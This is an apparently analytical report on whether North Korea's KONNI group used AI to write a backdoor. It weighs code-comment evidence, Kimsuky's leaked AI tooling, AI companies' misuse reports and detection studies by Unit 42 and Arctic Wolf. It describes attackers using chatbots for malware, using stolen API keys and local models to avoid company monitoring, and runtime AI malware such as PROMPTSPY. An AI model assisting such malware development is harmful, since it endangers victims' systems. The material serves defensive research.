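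The hackers did use the lures in attacks, but the evidence that AI made them is indirect. Genians noticed that the documents had very similar structures and writing styles, although their subjects ranged from cryptocurrency to game development. Two of them listed python-docx, a tool that lets a program create Word files, as their author. They were made almost two weeks apart in March 2026, but at the same minute of the day, after five in the morning. That pattern fits an automatic process well, but python-docx is not an AI tool, and a simple program that fills in a template would leave the same information. The case for AI therefore depends on the polished text and layout, just as the case for AI in KONNI's backdoor depends on style. Someone with KONNI's blockchain lures could check their listed authors and creation times too.

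The question about Defender is the best documented use of a chatbot. The logs contain the hacker's keystrokes, which spell out the question in Korean. The hacker put it through Google Translate and pasted the English version into a ChatGPT window. Other text in the logs has North Korean spellings, which the writer kept even after correcting other mistakes. A North Korean programmer who translated a request for code into English this way would probably get code with English comments, like those in KONNI's script.

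Genians concluded that the group was still learning how to build existing AI into its attacks, and found no sign that it was training its own models. Press reports went further, such as KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, but Genians mostly found other people's tools and instructions for using them. Genians itself is not entirely consistent about whether the group was already using AI in attacks or still preparing to.

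The study makes it more believable that KONNI would use AI, especially if the two groups belong to the same organisation. But it provides little evidence about the backdoor itself, because all the dates Genians gives for the AI-made lures are in 2026, after the first KONNI samples appeared, and the computers belonged to a sister group rather than to KONNI.

### What AI companies see in their users' accounts

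An AI company can often see both what a user asked and what the model answered, so its investigators don't have to infer AI use from the finished code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated checks and its investigators' work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a Chinese-speaking spying operation that used Claude to develop malware and look for flaws in security products. Anthropic's investigators could list the operation's main projects, estimate that it had about fifty targets and identify two of its members as university students in Hunan.

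AI companies had found North Korean users well before Check Point Research published its KONNI report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose users researched hacking tools, phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets. Some behaved like Kimsuky. OpenAI detected the accounts after a tip from another company and described their link to North Korea as potential. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes North Korean workers who used AI to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, and a North Korean malware campaign that Anthropic disrupted automatically. In the autumn OpenAI banned more accounts, whose users had worked on phishing and on malware for Apple computers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance*.

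These cases are relevant to the KONNI backdoor mainly because they show that people linked to North Korea were asking commercial chatbots about malware months before the October 2025 samples appeared. If KONNI used AI to write the backdoor, as Check Point Research suspects, it would not have been doing anything new for North Korean hackers.

The latest company reports contain little about North Korea. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test programs that exploit them. This is research into other people's software rather than writing a backdoor. The section on cyber operations in Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and has no North Korean case. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*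 (2026), covers only Chinese propaganda.

Microsoft has a broader view because it also studies attacks on its customers. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), from March, concentrates on North Korea's fraudulent remote workers and describes hackers' use of AI agents as early experiments. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), from October, ranks North Korean groups by how far they had adopted AI. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a summary of that ranking, three groups had built AI into all their work and two others had begun to use an AI hacking agent, though people still directed the operations. Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, was at the lowest level any of the groups occupied. KONNI, which Microsoft calls Opal Sleet, is not among the eight groups in the summary.

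None of these findings is about KONNI, but that is only weak evidence that KONNI didn't use AI. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable cases, not typical ones, so it probably wouldn't include someone who asked a chatbot for one short script. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may also spread their work over several companies' models, in which case each company sees only part of it. Anthropic also found attackers who used keys stolen from paying customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own. One of them ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

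An attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record of its use with an AI company. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and the prompts and answers then need never leave the machine. The developer has no account to ban and no conversations for investigators to read. The evidence is on the attacker's disk, and Genians found it there only because it had access to logs from Kimsuky's servers.

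It is uncertain how many attackers run models locally. Check Point Research found in early 2026 that criminals were keen on local models but disappointed with them. Forum users estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Most still preferred commercial models in July. If KONNI did too, an AI company may have a record of the conversation. But the forum users are mostly criminals, and a government hacking group has more money and better reasons to keep its requests private. Kimsuky's hackers ran models locally and also asked ChatGPT questions.

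### Malware that contains its own prompts

Investigators can read the prompts in the files of runtime AI malware such as PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes a more elaborate example, PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET discovered. PROMPTSPY converts the contents of the victim's screen into text and sends it to one of Google's Gemini models with a prompt written into the program. The model returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its position on the screen, and the malware performs the gesture.

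All of this is visible in the program, so analysts don't have to judge whether a code comment sounds AI-generated. But this evidence doesn't show who or what wrote PROMPTSPY.

Investigators may also find evidence of AI use on the victim's side. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google saw a suspected North Korean group abuse AI programming assistants that its victims, cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, already had. As with PROMPTSPY, this shows that attackers used AI during an attack, but not whether AI wrote their own code.

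### Where KONNI's comments rank

The table ranks these kinds of evidence by how well they can show that a model wrote a particular piece of malware, with the strongest first. The order could be different for another question.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and AI tool files that match the source code | VoidLink | A model wrote most of the program | How much a person corrected |
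| A company's records of prompts and answers | Anthropic's Chinese-speaking group | What a user asked for and received | Whether the attackers used the same code |
| Comments that a human author would have no reason to write | CANFAIL | A model probably wrote that part of the code | Who wrote the rest |
| Comments in a chatbot's style | KONNI | A model may have written or edited the code | Whether someone copied the comments or wrote them by hand |
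| AI tools on the attackers' computers | Kimsuky | The group had the tools and tried some of them | Whether it used them for any given program |
| Prompts inside the malware | PROMPTSPY | The malware uses a model while it runs | Who or what wrote the malware |

AI companies' records could be better evidence than leaked plans, since they may contain the code the model produced. They come second here because the companies mostly publish summaries, which outsiders can't compare with a malware sample. Outsiders also have to trust the company's account of who the user was.

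CANFAIL, in the third row, is malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group connects to suspected Russian attacks on Ukraine. It contains a lot of code that does nothing, apparently to distract analysts, and comments marking which blocks are unused. An attacker writing such code by hand would not normally label it, but a model asked for filler might well do so. KONNI's comment about the project identifier is weaker evidence of AI use, since a person could have had a use for it.

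As evidence that AI wrote a particular program, KONNI's comments are stronger than the traces on Kimsuky's servers, because the comments are at least part of the program in question. As evidence that a group uses AI at all, recorded keystrokes and a configured model are far better than one ambiguous line in a script.

The project identifier in that line might also lead to better evidence, because it should not turn up anywhere else by chance. If a commercial model wrote or tidied the script and the identifier was in the conversation, the company that runs the model could find that conversation by searching for the string, provided it had kept records. The search would fail if KONNI ran the model on its own computer or added the identifier afterwards.

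## Field measurements: whether AI-generated malware is harder to stop

Check Point told companies that AI makes a practical difference to their defences because AI-assisted malware "can change more rapidly and evade traditional, signature-based detection". Check Point is making two claims here, that attackers produce new versions faster and that security products miss them. Security companies have published some measurements of how often their products catch malware linked to AI, but much less on how quickly attackers write it.

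### Matching known files and watching behaviour

A signature is a description of malware that someone has already analysed. The simplest kind is a file's hash, which any edit changes. Better signatures describe a piece of text or code that several versions share, so they still match after small edits but not after a thorough rewrite.

The scrambling and obfuscation made KONNI's backdoor hard to detect with signatures. But every sample Check Point Research analysed contained the same project identifier, so a product able to read the decoded script could search for that string.

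Behavioural detection examines what a program does. In KONNI's attack, a shortcut that seemed to open a document started PowerShell, and a later step created an hourly task with a misleading name. If it had enough rights, the backdoor also set the antivirus to ignore part of the disk. Administrators schedule scripts and change antivirus settings too, so a good product looks for combinations of actions. For example, there is little legitimate reason for a shortcut from a newly downloaded archive to start a script that then weakens the antivirus. Rewording the backdoor's code would not change any of these actions.

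Behavioural rules can still fail if analysts write them too narrowly. In *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, Genians recommends watching for hidden tasks that imitate ordinary software and repeat every 5 to 35 minutes. A rule limited to those intervals would miss KONNI's hourly task. Attackers can also try to disable the security software itself. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that did this by loading a genuine but flawed driver, a program with deep access to Windows.

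### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published the most relevant measurement in August 2026. Its analysts gathered 405 files from the company's malware analyses, VirusTotal and published research. They included any malware in which AI was part of how the program worked, how it reached people or how the attackers branded it. They then searched records from customers' computers that ran Cortex XDR, the company's monitoring product, and found 12 of the 405. The product had raised alerts for all 12. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

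The 12 files are a narrow test of AI-generated malware. Eight are versions of the FunkSec ransomware according to Unit 42's file list, although its text counts seven. The other four belong to four different families, some with only a loose link to AI. The most widespread was a fake recipe app found at more than 50 organisations, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any AI-written code in it. The analysts included another file because attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded lures. FunkSec is therefore the main evidence about malware that a model helped to write.

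A product could also get a perfect score on so few files and still miss other AI-linked malware. One that catches 78% of such malware would catch 12 independent files in a row about one time in 20. But versions of one program tend to be caught or missed together. If each family therefore counts once, a product that catches 55% would catch all five about as often. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI-linked malware usually gets through, but a sizeable minority still might.

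An alert is also weaker protection than a block. Unit 42 writes that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, but its account of FunkSec mentions alerts for every version "that executed on an endpoint" (a customer's computer), which suggests that some versions at least started to run. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the products already listed any of the 12 files as known malware when the alerts came.

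The other 393 files never appeared on the monitored computers. Unit 42 sorts them into demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the demonstrations included a ransom demand with a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reported that roughly 97% of the samples never reached a real target, and Unit 42 makes a claim almost as strong. However, the records show only that these exact files did not turn up among one company's customers during the period searched.

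The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, and those from the company's file-analysis service cover June 2024 to June 2025. Unit 42 doesn't say when it collected the samples. KONNI's first known samples from this campaign reached VirusTotal in October 2025, so the search of customers' computers could not have found them. Any of the 405 files that attackers made after June 2025 would also count as "never seen", even though the search could not have found them. The newest records were about 14 months old when Unit 42 published the study.

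The search method is a bigger problem for testing Check Point's claim. Unit 42 looked for exact hashes, so if an attacker had changed one character for each victim, none of those copies would have matched. The count is therefore most likely to miss the fast-changing malware that Check Point warned about.

Evidence from outside Unit 42's telemetry also supports its conclusion about behaviour. In a PowerShell experiment, Pianese and colleagues found that AI-written scripts often triggered the same behavioural rules as real malware. Sandbox testing was one of the methods that caught Unit 42's samples. KONNI's backdoor might evade it better because it waits for mouse clicks, but people wrote checks like that long before chatbots existed, so this would be little evidence that AI makes malware harder to stop.

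### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf studied a much larger collection, 22,331 files from several malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026. It found them with YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns the user describes. Some rules matched signs of AI authorship, such as emojis, long comments and leftover disclaimers, while others matched code that contacts a language model.

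About 8% of the files (roughly 1,800) contained code for using a model at runtime, and about 7% contained a key to an AI company's service. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports a similar figure, more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that contact language models. Arctic Wolf describes much of this use as primitive, such as making up names or messages. A key inside the program is also a weakness for the attacker, because anyone who finds it can report it to the AI company, which can cancel it.

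Arctic Wolf found that signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files when its analysts collected them. This seems to support Check Point, and Arctic Wolf suggests that the attackers were evading detection or had built something new. But Arctic Wolf did not compare the files with new malicious scripts written by people, which scanners may miss just as often.

Some of the undetected files may also have been harmless or broken. An emoji in a script doesn't show that the script is malicious, and the analysts read only 92 files by hand. Among the malware that couldn't run, they found Python scripts that tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python component. These scripts crash before they can do any harm, so users are not harmed when a scanner misses them.

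Arctic Wolf also tested its own products against a subset of the malware in a laboratory. One product blocked "the majority of samples" before they could run, and others detected later actions such as creating scheduled tasks. Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many files it tested or how many got past every product, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the test.

The collection can't show whether the signs of AI authorship are reliable either, because Arctic Wolf's analysts chose files that had those signs. They would have chosen the same files whether 95% or only half were AI-generated. They also left out AI-generated scripts without any of the signs, and would probably have left out KONNI's backdoor because its comments are unreadable until decoded.

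Among the convincing signs are citation marks that the Chinese model DeepSeek adds to its answers after searching the web. Arctic Wolf found these marks in malware, where a person is unlikely to have typed them by hand, but they show only that those files contain a model's text. More than half the files in one hand-reviewed subset had names beginning with "deepseek_", but that share can't be applied to the whole collection because the analysts favored files with distinctive marks when choosing what to review.

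Analysts have to rely on other clues in compiled programs. Kaye told Zorz that log messages can survive compilation and may be unusually uniform and well spelled. A rule based on comments will miss these programs, so Arctic Wolf's mix of files may reflect its rules as much as what attackers are making.

### Whether attackers really work faster

Check Point Research doesn't say how long KONNI's backdoor took to develop. The October samples came three months before the report, but nobody knows how much of that time the attackers spent programming, so the samples aren't evidence that they worked quickly, though they may have.

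Other organisations have repeated the claim without measuring it. ThaiCERT wrote that AI reduced development time in the KONNI case but gave no figure. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) quotes Sergey Lozhkin of the security company Kaspersky as saying that AI lowers the time and cost of developing malicious tools. The article also lists AI-rewritten malware that is "harder to detect" among the trends Kaspersky sees, but gives no detection rate.

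Better evidence comes from other attackers. VoidLink's developer had a working toolkit in about a week, the clearest case of AI speeding up malware writing. The security company Bitdefender has studied APT36, a Pakistan-based hacking group. *APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, describes the group's switch to "vibeware", mediocre AI-written malware produced in large quantities. The group uses uncommon programming languages such as Nim and Zig to get past standard detection. KBI.Media's *Bitdefender Uncovers "Vibeware"* (2026) adds that new versions appeared almost daily, and that Bitdefender had only medium confidence that APT36 was responsible. This case most closely matches Check Point's warning, and the attackers seem to have gained quantity rather than quality.

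Kaye offers a rare comparison with the time before AI. She says advertising fraud campaigns used to involve tens of fake apps and now involve hundreds. That is one analyst's impression, and most of the apps' content is not malware code, but FunkSec's pace has no earlier baseline at all. Arctic Wolf's monthly counts jump from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which Arctic Wolf links to the release of a DeepSeek model that January. But the counts begin after the release, so they can't show what was normal before it. From March onwards they fluctuate without a clear upward trend.

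Attackers can also vary their malware quickly without AI. Genians examined 13 Kimsuky shortcut files from August 2026 and found that all used the same decoding method with different keys. It concluded that the group had probably used a builder, an ordinary program that fills in a template. All 13 files contained the same false file description, so a simple signature could have caught them all.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by Marcus Hutchins, argues more broadly that AI has not given attackers a new kind of speed. Hutchins notes that SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program from 2003, doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins thinks most attackers would rather buy a finished criminal service than build a tool with AI. The argument is persuasive about how fast attacks spread, but it answers Check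 Point less well, because Check Point's claim is about how fast attackers can change their code.

Faster production could make signature-based products less effective even if each version is no harder to catch than before. Suppose a company needs two days to find a new version and send its customers a signature. If the attackers release a version every ten days, the product fails to recognise the newest one 20% of the time. If they release one every day, the product never recognises the newest one. A behavioural product would work equally well in both cases, as long as the versions keep doing the same things.

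This matters less for a small, targeted attack, because a script that an attacker uses only once has no signature in advance, whether a person or an AI wrote it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes the network-mapping script that Huntress analysed and says signatures are ineffective against it because it was a one-off. The attacker otherwise used familiar methods, logging in with stolen credentials and taking data out with legitimate cloud tools.

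### What development teams can do

Very little of the advice that followed the KONNI report depends on AI. The table lists the main recommendations and the part of KONNI's attack that each would address.

| Advice | Given by | Part of KONNI's attack | Does the adviser sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop harmful files in chat and developer tools | Check Point | The archive stored on Discord | Yes |
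| Restrict and monitor access to development and cloud systems | Check Point | What the attackers could reach from an infected computer | It sells monitoring, but companies can restrict access themselves |
| Use "AI-driven threat prevention" | Check Point | Files that no scanner has seen before | Yes |
| Quarantine shortcut files inside ZIP archives | Genians | The first file that the victim opened | Many existing filters can do this |
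| Monitor computers for suspicious chains of actions | Genians | PowerShell, the hourly task and the antivirus changes | Yes, as Genian Insights E |
| Inspect files, secure developers' computers and build security checks into development | ThaiCERT | Several steps, without details | No, it is a public body |

Quarantining shortcut files is probably the most worthwhile defense. A genuine client has almost no reason to send a Windows shortcut in an archive, so the rule would rarely block legitimate files. Genians recommends this for email in a report on a different KONNI campaign. A development team would have to apply it to web downloads as well, since the archive in this attack came from a Discord link.

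Restricting access would limit the damage if someone opened the file anyway. If developers used an ordinary account for daily work, the backdoor would not have the easy route to administrator rights that it relied on. Keeping wallet keys and production passwords off their computers would leave the attackers less to steal. A company can also set alerts for new antivirus exemptions and for remote support software that its staff did not install.

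Arctic Wolf sells a stricter control that blocks all scripts, including PowerShell and Python. That would stop a backdoor like KONNI's, but many developers run scripts all day, so a team would have to allow the ones it needs.

All these measures would work equally well against malware that a person wrote. Even Check Point's "AI-driven" product is meant for previously unseen malware, whether or not a model wrote it. Hutchins argues that defences effective against even the fastest attacks are not new and don't require AI. Unit 42 also found that existing methods were enough, but those methods include products its parent company sells.

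Developers also face North Korean attacks that don't use shortcut files. TrendAI describes a group that posed as recruiters and sent programmers coding tests. Just opening the test project in VS Code, a popular code editor, could run the malware. In March 2026, TrendAI counted more than 750 infected code repositories. A blockchain team that blocked every shortcut file would still be exposed. Opening unfamiliar projects on a separate machine with no passwords or keys on it would help against both kinds of attack.

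AI probably matters most for advice about recognising fake documents. Genians found that some of Kimsuky's August lures listed opencode, an AI programming agent, as the software that produced them, and it warns against judging a document's safety by its quality. Those lures were careless, and a finance clerk might have noticed that they still had "(temporary value)" where real figures should have been. A developer reading a polished blockchain proposal may find nothing wrong with the text, and would do better to check the type of every file in the archive before opening any.
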